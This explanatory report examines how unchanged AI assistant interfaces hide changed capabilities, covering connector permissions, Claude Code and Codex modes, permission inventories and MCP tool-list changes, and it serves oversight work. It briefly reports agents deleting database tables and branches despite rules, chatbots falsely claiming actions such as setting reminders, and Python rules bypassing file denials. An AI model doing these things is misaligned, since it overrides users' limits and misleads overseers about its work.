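# When identical interfaces hide different AI capabilities: keeping what people see in line with what a system can do

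## How an AI system can change behind the same screen

An AI assistant is a language model joined to software that lets it act, for example by reading a mailbox, editing a file or running a command on a computer. People use it through an interface, usually a chat window, which can stay the same while the software behind it gains or loses abilities. The people responsible for the assistant then supervise it with an outdated understanding of what it can do. Security researchers treat this problem as a question of permissions. Interface designers have an older name for part of it, the mode error.

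Two chat windows with the same name, icon and text box can look identical until the user enters a request. In this example, a user asks the assistant in each window to reply to Dana and say that the meeting is moving to Thursday, and both assistants mistakenly write Tuesday. The first can search the mailbox and write drafts but not send email, so it saves its reply as a draft, and the user corrects the day before sending it. The second can also send email and is allowed to do so without asking, so Dana receives the wrong day.

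Anthropic has expanded what its assistant, Claude, can do in Gmail. An early help page, *Using the Gmail and Google Calendar Integrations*, described a link to Gmail that let Claude search email but not create or modify it. Anthropic later added drafting, and then sending, whose absence Schoon called "a notable omission" in *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval*. By default, Claude asks before it sends an email, but users can let it send without asking.

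### The parts of a deployed system

What such an assistant can do depends on more than the model, which reads the request and picks the next step. The model acts through tools, which are operations it can call, such as creating a draft or deleting a message. A connector is a packaged link to an outside service that supplies a set of tools. Credentials are the keys and sign-ins that make the service accept a call, and their access is divided into scopes, such as "read mail". The permission mode determines which actions need approval and who or what gives it. Instructions, such as "always show me the draft first", are text that the model reads but may not follow. An enforced rule is a limit that software applies whatever the model does. The environment is the machine, folders and network that the assistant can reach. The harness is the software that connects all of these to the model.

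From here on, "capability" means something the deployed system can do in the world, such as sending an email. The system's effective permissions are everything its tools, credentials, rules and environment together allow it to do, regardless of what the settings page shows.

An ordinary chat screen shows few of these parts, though it usually shows the model's name. In Claude, the user can click a plus sign to see the connectors, where "Gmail" appears with a switch beside it. The tools are harder to find. On the *Gmail* page of its connector directory, Anthropic advertises drafting, summarizing and searching, but the list underneath has more than twenty tools, including send_message, forward and trash_thread. The user sees credentials once, at sign-in, and may never see the instructions or environment.

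A missing tool list causes problems even for people who build agents. In a study of AgentUXlab, a system for prototyping agent interfaces, *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) reports that participants struggled to form an accurate picture of an agent when they did not know which tools it had, and then struggled to debug it or change its behavior.

### When an interface hides a difference

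Write s for the complete state of the system at one moment, with all the parts above. Let V(s) be what an observer sees in that state. Let R(s) be the set of actions that the system can complete, where "can" means that the tools, credentials and enforced rules would let the action through, if necessary after someone approves it. The interface hides a difference between two states when

V(s₁) = V(s₂) but R(s₁) ≠ R(s₂).

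When Claude could only draft emails, Google's consent screen for Claude already mentioned permission to send them, according to Fyxer, a company that sells an email assistant. Anthropic had not yet switched sending on. Claude can now send emails, and the screen mentions sending permissions, according to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*. A user who read the screen carefully would have learned the same thing about sending before and after the change.

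People reason from V back to R because they have little other evidence. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115. Practitioners built their understanding mostly from outputs, file changes and logs; "I only understand the output of what it's giving me," one said. In the survey, 73.0% rated their understanding as full, yet 62.6% had doubts about actions that agents claimed to be taking. These self-ratings measure confidence rather than accuracy, but the two figures are hard to reconcile.

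R alone misses something important. Some actions in R wait for a person, whom the system asks through a permission prompt: a request, shown while it is working, to approve or refuse one action. The others are unattended actions, which the system can take without a person approving each one. Call that second set U(s). A change of permission mode can leave R as it was and alter only U, so a full comparison of two states has to look at both sets. For the email assistant the cases come out like this:

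| State | Can it send at all? | Can it send unattended? |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting tools only | No | No |
| Sending tool added, approval required | Yes | No |
| Same tool, Auto mode on | Yes | Yes, unless an automated check flags the message or the organization requires approval |

Anthropic's product went from the second row to the third. An older version of *Use Google Workspace connectors* states that Claude asks by default before it sends, replies to or forwards email. The newer version adds the words "outside Auto mode" and warns that the automated check can miss risky actions. Both versions list the same things Claude can do to outgoing mail.

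OpenAI's coding agent Codex has separate settings for the two layers. *Agent approvals & security* explains that "sandbox mode" governs what Codex can technically do when it runs a command, such as where it can write and whether it can reach the network. "Approval policy" governs when Codex must stop and ask, for instance before it leaves the sandbox. *Auto-review* describes a further setting that lets a second agent approve or block eligible requests in the user's place, while the sandbox, the approval policy, and the limits on files and network stay the same. This automatic reviewer enlarges U because no person now approves each step. It can also reduce R slightly, because its default policy refuses critical-risk actions, some of which a user might have approved.

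### Three observers

V depends on who is looking, which the definition leaves open. A user sees the chat, the prompts and perhaps a status line. An administrator sees the organization's settings. A reviewer, meaning someone who assesses the system for security or compliance, works from documents, tests and whatever logs exist. A change can therefore be visible to only one of them.

On Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, an owner decides whether members may let Claude send email without asking each time. Changing this setting need not change anything in a member's chat window. If a member then turns on Auto mode, the owner's settings page can look the same as before. Whether Claude sends a particular email without asking depends on both choices, so neither person can be sure from their own screen whether it will.

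Outside researchers sometimes see what the interface hides from users. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried every permission setting in five commercial agents in May and June 2026. With draft creation set to "Needs approval", Claude created a Gmail draft without showing an approval prompt. Claude logged its tool calls in the browser's console, which the researchers had open, and the entry for the draft read `approvalRequired: false`. They reproduced this at least three times in fresh sessions and reported it to Anthropic in July. The other two settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so a user who noticed could stop the automatic approval only by blocking the tool. An unsent draft does little harm, but the finding matters because the settings page, where a careful user would look, did not accurately reflect U.

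A reviewer can also have an incomplete picture of what a system can do. In a separate setup guide for the Gmail connector, Anthropic states that Claude "can't create, send, or modify messages", which contradicts the company's own tool list. Someone who approved the connector based on that guide would have thought it was read-only. Logs don't reliably solve this, since somebody has to turn them on first. Codex can export a record of each approval decision, including whether a user or the configuration made it, but OpenAI leaves that export off by default.

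Capability disclosure means telling the people responsible for a system what it can now do and what has changed. Re-consent means asking them to approve something again because it has changed since they approved it. Connectors make re-consent a recurring need because their tools can change after approval.

### Modes and mode errors

Designers of keyboards and text editors faced a simpler form of this problem long ago. In his book *The Humane Interface*, the interface designer Jef Raskin proposed a test that DePaul University's course page *Modes* reproduces. An interface is modal for a given gesture when its response depends on its current state and that state is not the user's "locus of attention". With Caps Lock on, for example, the same key types a capital letter, and people find out by looking at what they have typed. A mode error is an action taken in one state of a system that would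 be right in another. In the book's section *3-2. Modes*, Raskin called modes "a significant source of errors, confusion, unnecessary restrictions, and complexity".

The request about Dana's meeting is a gesture in this sense, and it meets the second condition. Whether it meets the first depends on where the user's attention is. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, prints its permission mode in a status bar, so V differs between a session that requires approval for most actions and one that does not. But if a developer is reading code higher up the screen and not attending to the bar, the interface is still modal by Raskin's test. That test is stricter than the V and R definition, which considers what is on display but not whether the user is attending to it. Research on cockpits and web browsers bears on how much of what is displayed people fail to notice.

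In Claude Code, the shortcut for switching permission modes can itself cause a small mode error. Pressing Shift+Tab moves the session to the next mode, so users press it to leave plan mode, in which Claude researches and proposes changes but does not edit the source. But if Claude has finished its plan and is waiting for approval, Shift+Tab approves the plan and Claude starts editing. Anthropic documents this behavior and advises pressing Esc first.

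Agents also differ from Caps Lock in two ways that make the problem harder. First, the user presses Caps Lock, whereas an update can move an agent into another mode. Starting with version 2.1.283, Anthropic made auto mode the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal sessions of Claude Code on every plan. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions instead of the user. The program shows a notice only the first time this happens. Second, an agent chooses its own operation, whereas a key has only a few possible effects. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) observes that a coding agent reads a request, selects an operation and runs it, while the person sees a single turn in a chat.

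### Three neighboring problems

An AI that lies about itself is a separate problem, because the definition doesn't refer to what the model says. Every assistant described so far could answer each question truthfully and still surprise its user, because the user had no reason to ask. Making the model honest would not have made the sending tool visible on the screen. But if an observer relies on the assistant's own account, that account becomes part of V, and a false one can hide a difference.

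Software faults are closer to the cases this report covers. Yan reconstructed 30 episodes from public bug reports in which a coding agent, or the state of its controls, departed from what the user expected. In one, a developer had written rules to stop Google's Gemini CLI from deleting branches, which are separate lines of work in a code repository. The tool listed 14 such rules as active, but the agent twice deleted a branch because the program never applied the rules to shell commands. Strictly, the definition covers this case, since the listing would have looked the same if the rules had worked. But programmers can fix a defect like this without changing anything the user sees. Yan counts only 3 episodes of this kind. In 17 others, the control worked as built, but the user could not see what it covered or which part of the agent enforced it. For example, one user's safety rules loaded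 only when Claude Code opened a file through one particular tool, but the agent was editing files through shell commands. Yan chose the episodes for their detail, so the counts don't show how common either kind is.

Finally, a more skilled model may write a better email with the same tools, but its R has not changed. This distinction is less clear when a tool is very general, such as a command shell, because a more skilled model will get results with it that its predecessor could not. R as defined already included those results, which is a reason to base the list on tools and credentials rather than on what the model has done so far.

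### More power than people think, and less

Other cases share the dangerous error in the email example, where the system can do more than people expect. Michael and Roesner found no permission settings for the remote browser that ChatGPT's agent mode works through, yet the agent freely took actions, such as opening Gmail, that needed permission in the ordinary chat. Yan calls the extreme case "unseen capability", where the person did not know that the agent could do something at all. For example, a coding agent had a user's sign-in email address among the text available to the model, and the address ended up in the public record of a code change.

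A system can also have less power than its user expects, and this error gets less attention. Claude Code ignores a request for auto mode in a project's own settings file, and Anthropic warns that a terminal session may then start "with no error" in Manual mode, which asks before most edits and commands. A developer who leaves a long job running overnight can find it the next morning still waiting at its first question. An update can also reduce what a script is able to do. Some scripted runs with no permission mode set used to start in auto mode, but since version 2.1.302 they start in Manual, and Claude Code denies any call that needs approval unless the developer has arranged it in advance. Too little power can create a risk too, because the obvious response to a stalled job is to grant a broader mode than the job requires.

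The absence of approval prompts is an especially poor guide to what a system can do, because a user who relies on it alone could mistake a restricted system for an unrestricted one, or the reverse. Codex shows no approval prompts in a read-only sandbox with approvals switched off, where it can only read files. It also shows none with its full-bypass flag, which removes both the sandbox and approvals.

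## Comparing what the system can do with what people think it can do

The screen doesn't show what an assistant can do, so someone has to work that out from the parts of the system and write it down. Comparing this record with what the assistant's supervisors think it can do shows where they are watching for the wrong things.

### Listing effective permissions

Each entry should name an operation and the thing it acts on, because "file access" could mean reading one folder or deleting everything on the disk. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines an agent's effective authority this way, pairing each operation the agent can bring about at a given moment with the resource it affects. The definition covers what the agent can do directly and what it can do through any credential or tool server within its reach. The set R can be written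 down as a list of these pairs.

The comparison starts with the system's tools, including those that nobody installed. Claude Code, for example, has built-in tools for reading, searching and editing files, and a shell tool called Bash for running commands. Some of its abilities never appear as permissions because nobody has to grant them. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, commands such as `cat`, which prints a file, and `grep`, which searches one, run without a prompt in every mode, so an empty list of allow rules doesn't mean that every action waits for a person's approval.

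Listing what a system can do involves finding the credential each tool uses and what that credential gives access to. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, which hosts code in repositories. If the user signs in with an older kind of access token that has the "repo" scope, the assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, and it can use them in every repository the user can access. Summarizing the open issues in one repository takes only two read-only tools. A newer kind of token could limit the assistant to reading that repository, but the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code. People therefore grant the broad token, and the single word "GitHub" on a settings page can stand for hundreds of entries on the list.

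The next step is to write down the rules that allow or deny each operation. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then rules that require it to ask for permission, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. Written instructions go in a separate column, because Claude Code doesn't enforce them. The list should also include the permission mode, which determines what happens when no rule matches. For example, suppose a developer building an agent with Anthropic's toolkit puts only the Read tool on the allow list. In `dontAsk` mode, the software denies every other tool, but Anthropic warns that in `bypassPermissions` mode the same list "still approves every tool", including the shell and file editing.

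The next step is to identify which part of the software enforces each rule. *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, a University of Vermont guide for staff and students, explains that Claude Code can reach the same files through its built-in file tools or through shell commands and the programs they start. Claude Code applies permission rules itself, before a tool runs. The sandbox works at the operating-system level and restricts shell commands and the programs they start, but not the built-in Read tool. The university says "the most common mistake" is to assume that the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads.

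The two controls also differ in who can loosen them. Users can't override a deny rule that their administrator manages centrally, but they can widen what the sandbox lets programs read. The sandbox also may not be running, so it's worth checking. Claude Code's sandbox doesn't work on native Windows, and administrators have to turn on the setting that makes a missing sandbox a hard failure.

Finally, the comparison should include access left over from earlier sessions. When a user approves a shell command by clicking "Yes, don't ask again", Claude Code saves that approval permanently for the project, but the same approval for a file edit lasts only until the session ends. Approving a chain of commands with one click can save up to five rules. The `/permissions` command lists every rule and the settings file it came from. Leftover access may be harder to manage in other products. Michael and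 Roesner found that most of the commercial agents they examined let users change earlier permissions, but few of the 21 research proposals did.

An agent also keeps what it has read from a file in its working context after it loses access to that file, so Parkinson and colleagues would treat the session as holding sensitive data until the software discards that context.

### Permissions that contain other permissions

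A list of a system's direct permissions still understates what it can do if one permission gives it others. Permission to run programs is the clearest example. Anthropic warns that its rules against reading or editing a file don't apply to a Python script that opens the file itself. Restricting Claude's web tool to one site likewise doesn't stop a shell command from reaching other sites. A rule that allows `devbox run`, which starts commands inside a development environment, allows any command that follows it, including one that deletes the whole folder. According to teaching slides from UT Austin, none of these rules constrain a program once a shell command has started it.

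Suppose an assistant runs in Claude Code on someone's laptop, in Manual mode and without the sandbox. Its settings page has four lines: it may read the calendar, it may read and edit files in the project folder, it may not read the Payroll folder, and it may run any Python program.

| Action | Settings page | In practice | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read calendar events | Yes, unattended | Yes, unattended | The scope of the calendar sign-in |
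| Change calendar events | No tool for it | Yes, if the sign-in allows editing and a Python program can find it | The calendar service, which checks the scope |
| Read the Payroll folder | Denied | Yes, unattended, through Python | The file permissions of the user's laptop account |
| Delete files outside the project | Not mentioned | Yes, unattended, through Python | The same file permissions |
| Upload a file to a website | Not mentioned | Yes, unattended, through Python | The network's firewall, if there is one |
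| Send email | No tool for it | Yes, if a Python program can use a stored mail sign-in | The mail service |

Each line on the settings page describes its tool accurately, but the page as a whole is misleading. The Python tool lets the system do most of what the other lines leave out or forbid, and do it unattended.

Turning on the sandbox would shorten the list. Claude Code adds its file rules to the sandbox's limits, so a Python program could no longer open the Payroll folder and could reach only approved addresses. The Python rule should also be removed, because Claude Code sends commands that can't run in the sandbox back to the ordinary permission rules, where a broad allow rule could approve them. Permission to run Python adds much less in Codex, because OpenAI turns network access off by default and typically confines the agent to the current workspace.

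Rules like the one in this example are common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. It says 5% allowed any shell command and "another 43%" had rules for interpreters such as Python or Node, which it considers "essentially equivalent in practice". The wording leaves unclear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. The first reading seems more likely because 5 and 43 add up to almost 49.5, and it would mean that nearly half of active users had rules that amounted to allowing any code to run. On the second reading, the figure is nearer a quarter. The share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic had an interest in these figures because it published them to justify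 moving users away from manual approval, but they come from users' actual settings rather than a survey.

In auto mode, Claude Code suspends these rules so that commands go to its automatic reviewer. The settings file doesn't change, and the rules apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. Someone who reads only the file can't tell whether the rules are in effect.

Other permissions become dangerous in combination. Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026), in *The Vulnerability With No CVE*, describe three developers who had let AI agents run commands without individual approval on machines that also held credentials for a live company database. Two of the agents deleted tables in it while debugging. Both were temporary tables that a developer had just created and meant to rebuild, so the company lost nothing, but no control would have distinguished them from critical ones. Neither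 a report that approvals were off nor a list of credentials would have shown the combination. Salomon and colleagues, who work at a security company, have not released the underlying records and don't offer the case as evidence of how common the problem is.

Parkinson and colleagues point to another combination: private data, content from untrusted sources and a way to send information out. An agent with all three may follow a malicious instruction in the content and leak the data, even though each permission looks ordinary on its own.

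An agent can also reach data or actions through other agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) points out that an agent without access to sensitive data may still be able to approve someone else's access or influence an agent that has more permissions. The paper treats every connection between agents as two-way, because returned results can influence the agent that handed over the work. The inventory therefore needs to include what connected agents can do.

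### What a tool's description can show

Tool metadata is the easiest evidence to get about what a connector can do. It gives each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs the tool accepts. Many connectors supply it through an MCP server, a program that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking assistants to outside services. Metadata shows which tools exist and what their developers claim they do, but not which account a tool will use, what a particular call will do or whether the description is true.

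Sorting hundreds of descriptions by hand is slow, so a language model might do it instead. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this as groundwork for an experiment with 113 participants. Yan collected 538 tools from 36 MCP servers and selected 120, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Three people labeled each tool by what it could do, such as read, send, spend or delete, with multiple labels allowed. Yan used 20 of the tools to refine the model's instructions and held out the other 100 for the test.

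The model chose exactly the same set of labels as the people for 69.0% of the unseen tools. It agreed with them on the main action for 90.0%, but this looser measure allows missing or extra secondary labels. The stricter figure matters more for an inventory because, if a tool mainly reads messages but can also delete them, the looser measure would count the model's labels as correct even if they left out the deletion.

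The model still got the full set of action labels right for 72.5% of the 120 tools, much better than the 43.3% for keyword matching. But when Yan simulated rules that forbade one kind of action, the model's labels let through 14% of the tools that the rules should have stopped. When Yan had the model classify ten difficult tools ten times each, it also gave five of them different action labels from one run to another. Yan concludes that the classifier is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. It could reasonably draft an inventory for a person to check.

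A more basic limitation is that the people who labeled the tools read the same metadata as the model, without running the tools or inspecting the code. The 69.0% and 90.0% therefore measure agreement about unverified descriptions, and even a perfect score wouldn't mean the descriptions were accurate.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, collected 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers and used a language model to compare their descriptions with their code. It found mismatches in 1,907 tools (9.93%), and 35% of the servers had at least one. Another 2,170 tools had no description. In a hand-checked sample of 400 real tools, 96% of the reported mismatches were genuine. But about half of that sample was mismatched, a far higher share than in the full collection, so false alarms probably make up more than 4% of the 1,907.

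Some of the mismatches would badly mislead someone who copied an inventory from the descriptions. The inventory would list some things that the system can't do and omit some that it can. One tool was described as running database queries "safely", but it ran any query it received and saved the changes. Another was described as converting a "local" PDF, but it uploaded the file to an outside company. A trading tool's description said it would ask the user for confirmation before placing an order, but its code placed the order directly. In all three, the description included something that the code didn't provide, which was the most common kind of mismatch, at 35.4% of cases.

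The customer of a hosted service may not have the code to compare with its description. Someone can instead attempt the action on a harmless target, such as a dummy file or a test account, and record whether the software refuses. Salomon and colleagues recommend this for connectors whose access is too broad, to check whether the software denies a call outside the intended scope.

### What users assume an assistant can do

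Researchers can measure mistaken beliefs about an assistant only if they know exactly what it can do. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) uses WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with a free chatbot from April 2023 to May 2024. The chatbot used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models, and its published code shows that it had no tools. It could not open web pages, receive files, run programs or remember earlier sessions, so any request that assumed it could do one of these things was mistaken.

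The researchers screened 11,429 English-language conversations that contained Python code. Two language models, used in sequence, picked out those in which the user might have assumed the system had an ability it lacked. The researchers then checked these candidates by hand while viewing a third model's verdicts. After they removed duplicates and conversations partly in other languages, 754 remained, and 450 of these contained at least one mistaken assumption. The researchers sorted the mistaken assumptions into eight kinds, and a few conversations had more than one kind.

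| Kind | What the user seemed to assume | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | The assistant can open a link or consult a website | 221 |
| Algebra | It computes answers as a calculator does | 85 |
| Code execution | It can run a program and report the output | 84 |
| Non-text output | It can produce a picture, a plot or a sound | 62 |
| Session memory | It remembers an earlier conversation | 8 |
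| Local machine access | It can act on the user's computer, for example by copying text to the clipboard | 7 |
| Continuous training | It knows about software released after its training | 6 |
| Clear session | Typing "clear" resets the conversation | 5 |

The 450 conversations are about 4% of those screened. That is a minimum, because the models discarded most of the collection before anyone read it. But some users may have been testing the chatbot or pasting in homework without thinking about what it could do, so O'Brien and colleagues call these potential misconceptions.

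The assistant often failed to correct the user. Sometimes it refused outright or answered with a warning. At other times it did a different task, such as writing code for a plot that the user wanted to see. It also attempted sums and short programs without mentioning that it couldn't run them, and sometimes it claimed to have done things it couldn't do. When one user asked for a reminder to call someone in two days, the assistant replied that it had set one. It told another user that it had reviewed a file on GitHub and reported findings, though it could not have opened the file.

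The assistant explicitly refused in 138 of the 450 conversations, or 30.7%. This count comes from a search for phrases such as "I cannot", so it misses subtler corrections. The assistant refused in 62.9% of the conversations about pictures and other non-text output, but in 25.3% of those about internet access. A likely reason is that a text-only system can invent the contents of a web page far more easily than it can fake a picture.

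That difference may affect whether people learn. Using internet addresses as a rough stand-in for users, O'Brien and colleagues found that 26 of the 144 who assumed the system had internet access did so in more than one conversation. None of the 62 who asked for non-text output did it again. People may correct a belief once they see it fail. But as the researchers point out, users who got a clear refusal may have left, while those who got a convincing made-up answer had a reason to come back.

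The assistant is a poor source for an inventory of its own abilities. It sometimes claimed abilities it lacked, and it sometimes gave a false reason for a real limitation. It refused one request to collect data from a website because doing so was "unethical", when it had no access to the web. Simple tests don't settle the matter either, since a model can often predict the output of a short program without running it. One user, playing a chess-like game, asked the assistant to call a random-number function. It reported a 3, then said after several rounds of questioning that its numbers were hypothetical. O'Brien and colleagues cite a technical report that found OpenAI's later o3 model also frequently claimed to have taken actions it hadn't. An assistant's answer can suggest what to look for, but each entry in the inventory should come from the tool list, the credentials and a test.

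The counts are weak evidence about people today because many current assistants can search the web, run code and remember past conversations, so the same requests would often succeed. The study also could not show users underestimating an assistant, as in the email example, because its chatbot had no tools for them to overlook.

Mistaken beliefs persist when agents have tools. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), 31 people thought aloud while trying two working agent systems. The paper lists a mismatch between users' mental models and the agent as one of five barriers to using agents, and connects it with plans and boundaries that the agents didn't show. It doesn't measure how often people expected too little of the agents.

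### What practitioners can see

People who use agents at work have better evidence than the WildChat users had, but most of it covers only what the agent has already done. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73.9% of the 115 practitioners reviewed an agent's changes by hand, and 67.0% checked its logs or displayed reasoning. These records show only the permissions the agent has used, so a developer could review every change for a year without learning that the agent could delete the company's backups. Unused permissions may be the majority. In one vendor's analysis of cloud accounts, cited by Parkinson and colleagues, accounts used only 1% of the permissions they held.

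Even attentive practitioners did not understand everything the agent did. Some of the 18 interviewees didn't know how it decided when to ask for permission or how it used their data. One could not follow the sub-agents (helpers that the main agent starts), saying "honestly, you can't really perceive that." Another found individual permission messages easy to understand but, after bypassing them, was no longer sure what the agent was doing. A third refused several of Codex's requests while debugging. Codex then stopped asking and kept working, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still respecting the refusals.

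The interviews also give a reason to distrust the survey's high self-ratings. Almost half of the interviewees, who answered in their own words, described their understanding as partial or absent, compared with only about a quarter of the survey respondents, who chose from a list. The two groups contained different people, so the question format may not explain the whole difference.

Practitioners were firmer about what an agent should never have. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% would never give it administrator rights. Yet a rule that lets an agent run any Python program also lets it open every sensitive file that the user's account can open. Anthropic's figures and this survey describe different groups, so we can't tell from them how many people would refuse an agent sensitive data but have a rule that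 allows it. Someone could easily do both without noticing, because the rule mentions Python but not the files.

When Salerno and colleagues asked what would help, 57.9% chose persistent information or audit logs. One interviewee wanted a permanent place to see which permissions are active. Such a list would supplement a log of the agent's past actions by showing what it could do next.

### Recording the gap

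People's beliefs can be compared with the inventory only if both use the same terms. Questions should therefore be about particular actions, such as whether the assistant can delete a file outside the project, with the answers "no", "yes, after someone approves", "yes, unattended" and "don't know". A general question such as "Do you understand what it can do?" leads people to rate their own understanding, as they did in the survey. Users, administrators and reviewers should answer separately, before they see the inventory, since each of them sees a different part of the system.

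It also helps to ask people what they base their answer on. Yan's study of coding-agent incidents notes that a boundary may be a rule the model reads, a sandbox, or a pattern the person has noticed from watching the system. Someone who answers "it always asks first" may mean only that it has asked every time so far.

Salomon and colleagues offer a usable model for the record, with a lasting entry for each gap between what an agent can do and its mandate, which is what it has authority to do for a given task. Each entry includes the evidence, an owner, the date of the last check and a test for closing it. The mandate needs to be recorded separately because technical controls don't settle it. As *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains, the access controls of the large cloud providers can establish that an agent may call a service, but not that a specific call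 is authorized for this task and this user.

The proposal comes from a position paper, and its effectiveness is still untested. It also has no place for beliefs, which need a line of their own, since a permission can be fully authorized and still surprise the person using the assistant. With that line added, the entry for the Payroll folder might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Read files in the Payroll folder |
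| What the system can do | Yes, unattended, through a Python program |
| What people believe | User: no. Administrator: no, because of the deny rule. Reviewer: don't know |
| Mandate | None of the assistant's tasks involve payroll |
| Evidence | Settings file, permission mode, sandbox status and a test with a dummy file |
| Scope and dates | One laptop; date found and date last checked |
| Owner | The administrator of the laptop |
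| Change needed | Remove the Python rule and turn on the sandbox |
| Test for closing | A Python program tries to open the dummy file and the operating system refuses |

The same record should include cases where the system can do less than people believe, because someone may be relying on a function that doesn't exist. When the evidence doesn't settle what the mandate covers, Salomon and colleagues advise marking the case "unknown" and reviewing it rather than treating it as a violation.

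They also warn against closing an entry because the alerts have stopped. The agents in their example deleted two harmless tables, but the same permissions could have allowed a different command the next day. An entry can be closed once someone has tested that the action is now impossible, more limited or subject to approval, or once a named person has accepted the risk for a fixed period. If that person keeps the permission and tells everyone about it, someone also needs to ask the same people the same question again to check what they now believe.

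## Catching changes made after approval

An inventory describes the system as it was on the day someone checked it. A connector's provider may later add a tool, or the assistant's vendor may change a default setting, and neither has to ask the person who approved the earlier version. Whoever is responsible for the assistant needs a way to notice such changes and decide which ones need a new approval.

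### How a connector changes without a new approval

When a user connects an assistant to Dropbox, the assistant's software fetches a list of tools from the connector's server. The user approves the connection, but the provider can edit the list on the server at any time. After the software next fetches the list, the model can call any tool on it, including tools added since the user approved the connection.

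The provider can change more than the tool list. It can rewrite a tool's description, which the model reads to decide when to call the tool, so the same code may start running in new situations. It can change the inputs, so a tool that once needed only an email address also receives a name and a phone number. It can also add general instructions for the model and request wider scopes.

Users are most likely to notice a change that requires wider scopes. The outside service issues a credential limited to the scopes the user accepted, so a tool that needs a new scope normally won't work until the user signs in again. A new tool that fits within the old scopes needs no new sign-in, so a broader first grant lets a provider add more later without showing anyone a consent screen. Google's consent screen for Claude, for instance, mentioned sending email before Claude had a tool for sending it.

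### When a server has to announce a change

Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol, whose latest version came out on July 28, 2026. The protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows a server's list of tools to change over time. A server can declare that it sends notices when the list changes, in which case it "should" send one to each client (the assistant's side of the connection) that has subscribed to them. In a specification, "should" is a strong recommendation, not a requirement. A notice therefore arrives only if the provider supports notices and sends them, and the assistant's developer has subscribed.

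The notice indicates only that the list has changed, so the client has to fetch the whole list again to work out which tools are different. The rule covers only the server and the client, and doesn't require the client to tell the user about the change or ask for approval again.

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the requirement to subscribe among the differences from the November 2025 version, along with two changes that make tool lists easier to compare. A server can no longer give different lists to different connections, and it should keep the tools in the same order when nothing has changed. If two complete lists fetched with the same sign-in differ, the provider probably changed something. Lists can still vary with the caller's scopes, so someone who checks a connector from a read-only test account may never see the tools that a colleague's account receives.

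Clients also keep copies of the list to avoid fetching it constantly. Each list comes with a period during which the client can treat its copy as fresh, but Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) describes this period as a hint, and the provider may change the tools before it ends. A server can supply the period without offering notices of changes, and the client then detects a change only when it next fetches the list.

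Some clients have ignored notices. In the forum thread *MCP*, a user of the coding tool Cursor reported that its command-line version didn't fetch the tool list again after a notice, so new tools appeared only when the user restarted the session. The user wanted the tools sooner, but the delay also affects monitoring, because the running session can differ from the server's list and an unrelated restart can bring in tools the provider added hours earlier.

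### Read-only and destructive markings

The protocol lets providers mark each tool as read-only or destructive. According to a March post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, the defaults are deliberately cautious: a client should assume that an unmarked tool can change things, possibly destructively. But many providers leave the markings out, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

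Markings are hints, and nothing enforces them. A provider can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only, so the specification requires clients to treat markings as untrusted unless they trust the server. As of the March post, no client for the protocol displayed the markings in its approval prompts. Developers had proposed five additions, including markings for secrets and for unsafe output, but the July list of changes contains none of them.

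A monitor can learn more from a changed marking than from an unchanged one. A provider has little reason to falsely change a tool's marking from read-only to destructive, whereas a marking that stays read-only shows only that nobody has edited it.

A tool newly marked as read-only also needs a check. Some clients may skip approval for read-only tools from a trusted server. If a provider adds that marking to an unmarked tool, the assistant can start running it without approval, even though the tool's code hasn't changed.

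### How often connectors change

The security company PromptArmor tracked connectors for Claude and ChatGPT for about six weeks in 2026, from mid-May to the end of June. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* reports these counts:

| Change | Count |
|---|---|
| Connectors with any change | 931 of 2,517 (37%) |
| Tools added to existing connectors | 1,686 |
| Tool descriptions rewritten | 1,127 |
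| Tools with different inputs | 664 |
| Connectors that began giving the model instructions | 283 |
| New scopes requested | 86 |
| Connectors with a different server address | 50 |
| Read-only connectors that gained write tools | 21 |
| Tools reclassified from read-only to write | 12 |

PromptArmor sells monitoring for connectors, and its report ends with an offer of that service, so the company has an interest in making change look frequent and alarming. The title's figure of one change every nine minutes would come to about 6,700 in six weeks, but the kinds of change the report lists add up to fewer than 4,000. The larger figure must include other changes or come from a different way of counting.

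A connector can change without becoming riskier. A provider may rewrite a description to correct a mistake, or add a tool that searches files the assistant could already read. Some of the 12 reclassified tools may always have been able to write data and only now be labeled accurately. Many of the 283 connectors with new instructions were adopting a field ChatGPT had just introduced, and PromptArmor says most use it to help the agent work with the connector.

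The directories were also growing quickly. By PromptArmor's figures, the two together gained nearly 15,000 tools, but only 1,686 of those were added to existing connectors. Most of the rest came with new connectors, which someone still had to connect.

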